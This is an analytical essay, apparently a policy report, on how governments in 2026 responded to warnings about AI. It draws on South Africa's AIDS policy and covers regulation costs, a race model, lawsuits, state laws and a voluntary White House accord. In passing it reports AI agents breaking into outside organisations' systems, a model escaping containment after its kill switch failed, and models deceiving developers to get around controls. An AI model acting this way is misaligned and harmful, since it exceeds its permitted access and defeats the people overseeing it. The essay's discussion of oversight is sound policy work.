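Other evidence counts against the suspicion. Amodei was already asking the Senate for regulation in 2023, long before Anthropic took the lead. Altman and Musk supported a slower pace in 2026 although their companies were behind. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing safety. Trump undermined the suspicion when he asked what industry had ever called for regulation that would drive it "into oblivion and bankruptcy", since asking for rules that would bankrupt your own company is a sign of sincerity. His objection fails if the rules would instead enrich the companies,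 in which case Vance's objection is the one to take seriously.

Sacks told Amodei and Altman that he would support their decision if they were frightened enough to slow down, but that they needed nobody's permission. If they demanded regulation first, he wrote, it would be "another bid for regulatory capture" or an "election-season psyop". The challenge is fair up to a point, and Anthropic met part of it by inviting in outside evaluators without waiting for a law. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, so unwillingness to go first is weak evidence of bad faith. Sacks suggested that the companies agree among themselves, but competition law may forbid such a pact.

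Better evidence would come from comparing what companies say in public with what they do when legislators draft a rule. Altman asked the Senate to regulate AI in May 2023, but OpenAI opposed California's bill the following year. A company can have good objections to a particular bill, but if it praises regulation in general and fights every specific proposal, its public statements are weak evidence of what it wants. Internal documents would be stronger evidence, as they were against the tobacco companies.

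A rule that applied only to the largest developers, or that let a regulator block Anthropic's own models, would burden Anthropic more than a start-up, whereas a licence that every developer had to buy would burden the start-up more. In November Amodei published principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), along with the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. The company was accepting some burdens before any law required it to. But rules based on what one company already does will be cheapest for that company to follow, so legislators would need to hear from its competitors and from people outside the industry.

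Proof that the companies wanted favourable rules would be a reason to write different rules, but it would not show that the dangers were imaginary. Publicly run trials settled the question about AZT regardless of what its manufacturer wanted. The closest American equivalent for AI is the Commerce Department's review of new models, and the president would learn more about the risk from its findings than from the companies' motives.

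### Britain, the European Commission and China

Other governments heard the same warnings and responded differently, at least in public. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction, which had been Amodei's first reason for slowing down. But most of the leading AI companies are American, so Britain has less to lose than the United States if they slow down. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for one in September.

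The European Commission called for global rules the week Coxon resigned, before a planned meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Kayser-Bril writes that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had earlier repeated a warning of extinction and then pushed to weaken the AI Act.

Chinese officials have said since 2023 that AI should remain under human control. China used almost the same words after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The statement commits China to nothing specific, and Chinese companies still compete with American ones. But the statement is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that only China gains from talk of guardrails. Trump, who had called the danger a hoax two months earlier, said after the meeting that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails"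 were needed, but he gave no details.

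## What would acting on AI warnings cost, and does the cost explain the response?

One of Trump's objections to regulating AI was that it would bankrupt the industry and help China. Those would be serious harms, but only some responses to the warnings would cause them.

### What each measure would cost

| Measure | Who pays first | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and audits | Developers, or taxpayers if a public body does the testing | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
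| Incident reporting | Developers | Millions of dollars a year in staff time, plus legal risk |
| Liability for harm | Developers and insurers, instead of victims | Little unless harm occurs |
| A slower pace | Chipmakers, data-centre builders, some developers, people waiting for new uses of AI | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| A halt | The same people, and their lenders | More than a slower pace |

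Outside testing is cheap by the AI industry's standards. Britain spent an initial £100 million in 2023 on what is now its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission estimated the cost of its proposed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. For a system worth about €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's value in total. Frontier models need far more elaborate tests, but their developers also have far more money.

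A review before release also takes time. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* describes a June 2026 order in which Trump asked developers to submit their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. If a company earns $50 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10 percent, a month's delay would cost it about $400 million (50 billion × 0.1 ÷ 12). The cost would be lower if officials tested the model while the company was still finishing its own checks.

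Employing twenty people to write incident reports, at $500,000 each, would cost $10 million a year. Companies probably worry more about what competitors and lawyers would learn from the reports than about this cost.

Liability mostly changes who pays. Amodei warned that a network of hijacked computers could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the chance of $300 billion in damage is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $3 billion a year whether or not anyone is liable. Liability shifts that loss from the victims to the developer, until the developer's money runs out, which gives the developer a reason to spend more on prevention.

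The losses from slowing AI development depend on what slows and for how long. A limit on training the most advanced models would leave companies free to sell the models they already have. A halt to all development would also delay improvements that have little to do with the dangers, such as better tools for medical research.

### How much money depends on the pace

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they planned to spend up to $740 billion, much of it on data centres, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Britain's £100 million for testing was about 0.02% of the 2026 total.

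Governments also have a stake in this spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, about 4 percent of the US economy, accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the AI boom, other sectors would have grown faster and made up for some of the lost growth. Ordinary savers have a stake too, because in late 2025 seven large technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

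On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, the S&P 500 fell 0.48 percent and its technology sector 1.67 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If the companies in the index were worth about $65 trillion, as its level suggests, they lost roughly $300 billion in value that day. But oil prices and government borrowing costs were also rising, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, so the AI warnings caused only part of the fall.

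Even if they had caused all of it, the fall would not show what a slowdown would cost. Investors were reacting to a chance of one. An estimate would be:

cost of a slowdown = fall in the market ÷ increase in the chance of a slowdown

If investors thought a slowdown had become 5 percentage points more likely, its implied cost would be 9.6 percent of the market, or more than $6 trillion. If they thought it had become 50 points more likely, the implied cost would be about $600 billion. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no company had announced a halt to training.

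Share prices are better evidence of who would pay. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an index of chipmakers' shares fell almost 6 percent that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Luria explained that companies which buy chips could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they have. They may have less freedom to stop than he suggests, because the four companies and Oracle had already committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including leases of up to 30 years, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

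Not every company would lose from a slower pace, and the developers asking for one accepted that they would bear some of the cost. "Pacing will be well worth this cost," Altman wrote, according to ABC News.

### A rival that does not slow down

South Africa lost nothing to a rival by treating AIDS patients, and its programme would have saved the same lives even if Botswana had refused to supply ARVs to its own patients. A country that slows AI alone may fall behind one that doesn't, both militarily and commercially. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that treating American technological leadership as a security need lets the administration present slowing AI as the dangerous choice.

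A small example shows when this fear makes sense. Countries A and B each choose whether to race or slow down, and each outcome is scored relative to both slowing down. A country that races gains 1 point from having better AI sooner. If it races alone, it gains another 3 points from getting ahead, and its rival loses 3. The danger crosses borders, so each country loses 5 points if one races and 7 if both do.

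| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −8, B: −1 |
| A races | A: −1, B: −8 | A: −6, B: −6 |

If B slows, A does better by slowing too (0 against −1). If B races, A does better by racing (−6 against −8). The same is true for B, so each country wants to slow only if the other does. This happens whenever:

extra danger from a second racer < gain from racing < danger from one racer

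Here the figures are 2, 4 and 5. The gain of 4 is 1 point for better AI plus the 3 points that depend on who leads. A single country racing creates most of the danger, so once a rival is racing, staying out adds little safety and gives up a lot.

The choice changes if a leader thinks the danger is smaller. Suppose the danger subtracts 2 points from each country's score if one races and 3 if both do. Racing alone then scores 2, and each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both score −2, although they would have scored 0 if both had slowed. A leader who thinks there is no danger at all expects to score 1 if both race, and sees nothing to negotiate about. Two governments with identical interests can therefore choose differently because they disagree about how large the danger is.

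Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping a promise. In the original example, if A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that B will slow, slowing scores −4 on average and racing −3.5, so A races. At 90 percent, slowing scores −0.8 and racing −1.5, so A slows. A does better by slowing once the chance is above two-thirds. A country that can inspect its rival's data centres may reach that level of confidence without trusting the rival's leader.

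When the danger is smaller, knowing that the other side has slowed is not enough to deter cheating, which scores 2. But if the victim detects the cheating and starts racing too, the cheater scores −2. Ignoring any gain before the discovery, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one half. The threat of racing in response works only if the victim can catch up quickly.

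Real verification would be difficult. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an inspector would also need to know whether the computers inside were training a new model or running an old one. Researchers can also improve models by finding better methods, which may need few computers.

The example also treats the countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. Trump expected a slowdown to help China, while Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that in China the calls for one looked like an attempt to preserve America's lead. Either fear can be justified, depending on the agreement. Stopping both countries at the same level of ability would let China catch up, while limiting how fast each may improve would preserve the gap. Negotiators would have to decide how much of the lead to keep.

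### What Trump and Xi said and agreed

Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Agreeing to talks did not mean that China accepted the American warnings. On 14 September, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global rules.

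Ten days later Xi came to Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought such steps could help stop disputes from escalating.

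Trump ruled out going much further. As the summit ended, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He explained that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones.

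Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. But he also said that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting describes no specific way to do this.

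The most definite promise concerned weapons. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then said, more narrowly, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. A drone choosing a single target on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Without a way to verify compliance, each would have to trust the other.

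### Do the objections weaken when the measure is cheap?

In South Africa, the price of antiretroviral drugs (ARVs) fell, but ministers' objections did not weaken. Slowing AI has probably become more expensive, because companies have invested more each year. A fairer test of whether cost explains governments' responses is to compare how they treat cheap and expensive measures during the same period.

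| Government | Transparency and reporting | Slowing development |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Asks for voluntary reviews and accepts voluntary commitments, but opposes many state laws | Trump refuses |
| China | Requires many public AI services to register with regulators | Calls for human control, but dismissed the US debate |
| European Union | Requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents | Calls for global rules |
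| Britain | Tests models, but has put international principles ahead of a law | Calls for an agreement on human control |

All four governments prefer the cheap measures, although not always for the same purpose. China's registration rules, for example, are partly meant to control political content.

The American record fits the cost-avoidance explanation fairly well. The Trump administration refused to slow AI but accepted reviews, an incident channel and a voluntary accord with the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

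Cost is a weaker explanation for the response to binding rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the order criticised some laws that compel companies to disclose information, which is among the cheapest requirements a law can impose. The White House argued that companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules. A single federal law would remove that objection. Senators from both parties had been working on one before their talks stalled, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in September that he hoped to continue after the November elections. If the White House opposed a federal law that required little more than reports, the cost of compliance would be a poor explanation for its opposition.

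The other sign of cost avoidance is that a government gives way when somebody else offers to pay. Altman and Amodei offered to slow their own companies, and Trump still objected. But they could not cover the losses of Nvidia's shareholders or make up for any loss of the American lead, so their offer was much less complete than the free nevirapine that South Africa restricted. Trump's advisers had also told the companies they could slow down without permission.

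This pattern also doesn't show whether governments are responding to cost or to evidence. The warnings that call for cheap measures, those about misuse and deception, are also the best supported. The case for a halt relies much more on the danger of extinction, for which the evidence is weakest. A government that wanted to avoid costs would therefore accept the cheap measures and refuse a halt, but so would one that matched its response to the evidence.

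### When is weighing the cost a rejection?

A government can refuse to slow AI development without rejecting the warnings. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that heavy regulation would "lose the race to China" and that the country had to "strike the right balance". Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still agree with him. Bessent argued on safety grounds that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If he is right, a slowdown by the United States alone would reduce one danger and increase another. South Africa's government made a similar choice in October 1998, when it accepted that AZT worked but decided to spend the money on prevention.

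Trump sometimes argued this way too, but he also called the danger a hoax, which is a claim about facts. He often made both arguments together. On 26 September he compared the warnings to other supposed hoaxes, then said the people giving them wanted "to stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". The cost of slowing is a reason not to slow, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary. A leader who treats it as evidence is avoiding the cost in the same sense as a minister who doubts that a drug works because it is expensive.

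The two-country example suggests one way to tell whether a leader accepts the danger but refuses to slow because of a rival, or thinks the danger is imaginary. The first has a strong reason to want a way to verify the rival's promises, since it would make slowing safer, while the second has no use for one. In September Trump did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, but by November he was talking about joint guardrails. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If either proposed a way to check the other's promises, that would be better evidence of what he believes than another statement about human control.

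## Which safeguards would limit the damage if a government wrongly rejected AI warnings?

South Africa's government was withholding a medicine, so judges could correct it by ordering ministers to stop. A government that wrongly rejected AI warnings would mostly be failing to act while private companies built the systems. Some safeguards could bypass that government, because people don't need a president's permission to sue a company, test a model or report an accident. These safeguards would work only if someone else had the power to make companies change what they do.

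### Courts

South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign sued ministers under a constitutional right to health care, which Americans do not have. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the US constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from harm by private parties. To force the federal government to act, a plaintiff usually needs a statute that requires it to. In 2007, Massachusetts and other states used the Clean Air Act to win a case against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because of scientific uncertainty. The court ruled that the agency had to justify its decision with reasons the act allowed. Congress has passed no comparable law on AI.

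On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices. They allege five such practices, including building AI that improves itself and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). They rely heavily on statements by the companies' executives, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

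Quoting the executives makes it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but it does not show that they have broken a law. The statute also requires private plaintiffs such as these groups to show that they have lost money or property. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count the resources it spends on countering a harmful practice. The order the groups want is the hardest part, because no regulator can tell a Californian judge which models are safe. In South Africa, the judges lifted restrictions on a drug that the regulator had already approved.

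State attorneys general can sue without showing a loss of their own. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and in September he asked for a temporary order to stop the company building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). In October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), so members of Trump's own party were asking judges to act when he would not.

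Unlike the non-profit groups, these states also have people who say the product has already hurt them. The TAC had patients, and the nearest equivalent here is the families of teenagers whom ChatGPT allegedly encouraged to harm themselves. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models until the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge could easily accept the claims about children and order better parental controls without restricting self-improving models.

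OpenAI has paused training its most capable models and told Reuters that it would not resume without additional safeguards. Bot Mutiny notes that the pause came after Florida's request, but the request may not have caused it. The request was still pending in mid-November. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) links to a report that the company paused training because a model had escaped containment and its kill switch had failed.

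### States

The Western Cape's early supply of AZT protected only babies born in the province. A US state's rule for AI developers can reach much further, because a company that changes how it builds a model to comply with California law usually changes it for everyone.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow what they publish. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten and a half minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027,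 with a 72-hour deadline for reports and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

The federal government has tried to stop such laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most to lose, having passed more AI rules than any other state since 2016. An executive order cannot override, or "pre-empt", a state law by itself. Only the constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised can do that.

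A year later, the order had achieved more through pressure than through court rulings. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California has held out better so far. A federal judge refused to suspend its law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

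Congress could override state AI laws, which the order could not do. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. California's and New York's laws cover many of the same areas.

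In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, so that stronger state laws would survive. If a later government stopped enforcing the federal rules, the states could keep enforcing theirs, whereas the original version would leave hardly anyone able to enforce any rules. The Democrats who won Congress in November may prefer Trahan's version, but they would still need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

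### Technical bodies

South Africa's Medicines Control Council decided which drugs could be sold, but the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute have no such power over AI models. They test models that developers agree to share, and their influence depends on what they find and whether they can publish it.

The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants the government to stay out of the industry's way. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick dropped "Safety" from the name in June 2025. No act of Congress created it, so an administration could replace its leaders or close it without anyone's approval. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the government's vaccine advisers, doctors could sue because a statute required a balanced committee. Nobody could make that argument for the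 centre's staff. According to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026), the June 2026 proposal by Obernolte and Trahan would have written existing federal AI programmes into law. A statute would not make the centre independent, but it could give somebody grounds to sue if a commerce secretary dismissed its staff.

Some proposals would give the government more power without making its mistakes easier to correct. A bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The president can dismiss the secretary who would give the order, so the power is useful only while the president believes the warnings.

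Britain's institute is also part of a government department and has no statute of its own. Current ministers take the warnings seriously, so it has not had to contradict them in public. It matters more as a check on Washington, because an American president cannot dismiss British officials. But the companies it most needs to examine are American and give it access voluntarily. If they stopped under pressure from their government, the institute could test only what they had already released.

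### The European Union

European officials have the strongest legal powers outside the United States. Since August 2025 the AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models, ordering companies to restrict or withdraw them in Europe, and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of annual worldwide revenue.

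The Act also lets an independent panel of scientists formally alert the Commission about a particular model, though the Commission may still decide to do nothing. The signatories of the Durban Declaration had no such formal route to South Africa's government.

Officials have begun to use these powers. The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations, but legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises. One difficulty may be that the Act's duties concern models sold in Europe, while several of the incidents happened during testing. A developer could also withhold its newest model from Europe and keep training it in the United States. That would spare Europeans some misuse but would not protect them from a system that escaped control elsewhere.

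### Insiders and incident reports

Leaks exposed two studies that South Africa's government was withholding, but in AI, companies hold most of the important documents. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. If the report is right, the people best placed to prevent the attacks had recognised a danger, and nobody outside the company could act on what they knew.

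California's law now forbids developers to punish some of these people for speaking up, and requires the largest companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel for them. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while doing other work has to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports that an employer has broken a rule. The new law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, but not to a newspaper. In South Africa, press coverage made the leaked studies hard to ignore. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in 2025 to protect AI workers more widely, but Congress has not passed it. In Europe, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

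Incident reporting should not depend on anyone's courage, but a reporting rule covers only what it defines as an incident. Most of the events that California defines as "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or a catastrophic harm that has already happened. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could plausibly decide that a similar attack did not need reporting.

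So far the public has relied on what companies chose to disclose. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have described incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, but outsiders cannot tell how many cases they left out. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios reported. The commission may not be a reliable check on the president, however, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead Trump's AI task force.

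### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, accepting what it calls four layers of controls. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor will check it again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

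The document includes no penalties. TechSpot points out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the industry should police itself.

On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on dates, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026):

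| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

The auditors have no deadline. Audits by a firm that the company chooses and pays have a poor record without outside supervision. Enron's auditor approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After the company collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the Accord has no equivalent.

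Trump's government seems to accept the warning that models can act against instructions, although he called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September. Two weeks later he signed a text in which companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". He would have had little reason to ask for this promise if he thought the danger was imaginary. His government has already followed up by setting dates.

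Trump has shown much less sign of accepting the warnings about loss of control or extinction. On the day of the signing, Vice President Vance praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The signatories also have influence over the government that is supposed to oversee them. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Better evidence will come when a company misses a deadline or an auditor finds something serious, and the government has to decide whether to act.

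### Would any of these be fast enough?

Mbeki's government restricted nevirapine until South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled, two years and eight months after his speech on AZT. Amodei wrote on 12 September 2026 that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which is less time than passed between Mbeki's speech and the ruling.

The TAC won its first order after 115 days and its final one after 318. If the San Francisco lawsuit moved at the same pace from 12 November 2026, the non-profit groups would win a first order on 7 March 2027 and a final one on 26 September, two weeks after the end of Amodei's period. In South Africa an appeal suspended the first order, and the same could happen in California. The estimate is also optimistic, because American lawsuits against large companies often last for years.

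The technology would keep changing in the meantime. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete went on doubling about every seven months, then over the 32 months that South Africa's courts and ministers took, the tasks would become longer by a factor of:

2^(32 ÷ 7) = about 24

By the time a judge ruled on a model, the company would be selling a far more powerful one. An order about the company's methods, such as one requiring outside tests, would therefore stay useful longer than one about a particular model.

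| South African safeguard | Nearest AI counterpart | Could it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Court | Lawsuits against developers | Yes, if a judge grants a temporary order |
| Western Cape's own programme | California's and New York's laws | Partly, since companies must publish their plans, but penalties come after violations |
| Medicines Control Council | American and British testing institutes | Yes, if companies share models before release |
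| Leaks to newspapers | Whistleblowers | Yes, if somebody acts on the warning |
| The TAC's patients | Families suing over chatbots | No, because they sue over harm already done |
| No close equivalent | European Commission | Yes, for models sold in Europe |
| No close equivalent | Auditors under the Accord | Yes, if the company acts on the findings |

Penalties, legal damages and most of California's incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. They are still useful for cyberattacks, because a first attack can do limited harm and teach defenders how to stop the next. The prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. But a safeguard that relies on learning from an earlier incident would be worthless against a permanent loss of control. Elections are slower still. Trump's term ends in January 2029, 28 months after he called the danger a hoax.

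Amodei's timeline may be much too short. If Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani are right that institutions will set the pace of AI's effects, courts and legislatures will have more time to act. OpenAI also made a correction faster than any in South Africa when it paused its own training without waiting for a judge. It could do so because its leaders already took the danger seriously. Such a safeguard lasts only as long as the company's leaders think it is worth the money.

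### Could strong safeguards protect a mistaken warning?

In 1977 Canadian researchers found that large doses of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, gave male rats bladder cancer. A 1958 US law forbade any food additive that caused cancer in animals and did not let officials consider whether people were also at risk, so they proposed a ban. After a public outcry, Congress suspended the ban, required a warning label and asked for more research. Scientists eventually found that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in people. Congress removed the label requirement in 2000, 23 years after introducing it.

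The warning about saccharin was reasonable when the researchers gave it, but the law made it hard to withdraw. A warning about AI could also become hard to withdraw. A judge who froze new models might later ask the companies to prove them safe, which nobody can do completely. Auditors whose business depends on finding dangers would have a reason to keep finding them. The largest companies might come to like rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Meanwhile, patients would go without any treatments the frozen models might have helped discover.

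One safeguard is a time limit that ends a restriction unless its supporters can justify it again with current evidence. Obernolte and Trahan's draft put such a limit on its ban on state laws, and restrictions on developing models could have one too. When a restriction comes up for renewal, several years without an incident would not prove that a warning about AI was wrong. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. Tests designed to provoke the feared behaviour would be much better evidence if they repeatedly failed to do so in more capable models.

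Starting with reporting and testing also limits the cost of acting on a mistaken warning, since companies will have spent some money collecting the evidence that shows it was wrong. A halt costs far more and produces less evidence about the models it stops companies from building.

A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Bot Mutiny. The suit could expose a pact that used safety as an excuse to limit competition, but it could also punish one made sincerely for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. Judges who followed that decision might never consider whether the danger from AI was real, so companies that wanted to slow down together would need permission from Congress.

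A testing body needs to be as willing to reassure people as to alarm them. South Africa's Medicines Control Council asked for the same kind of evidence when it refused Virodene as when it approved nevirapine. An AI institute could build a similar reputation by saying in advance which test results would lead it to withdraw a warning, and publishing the results whatever they showed.
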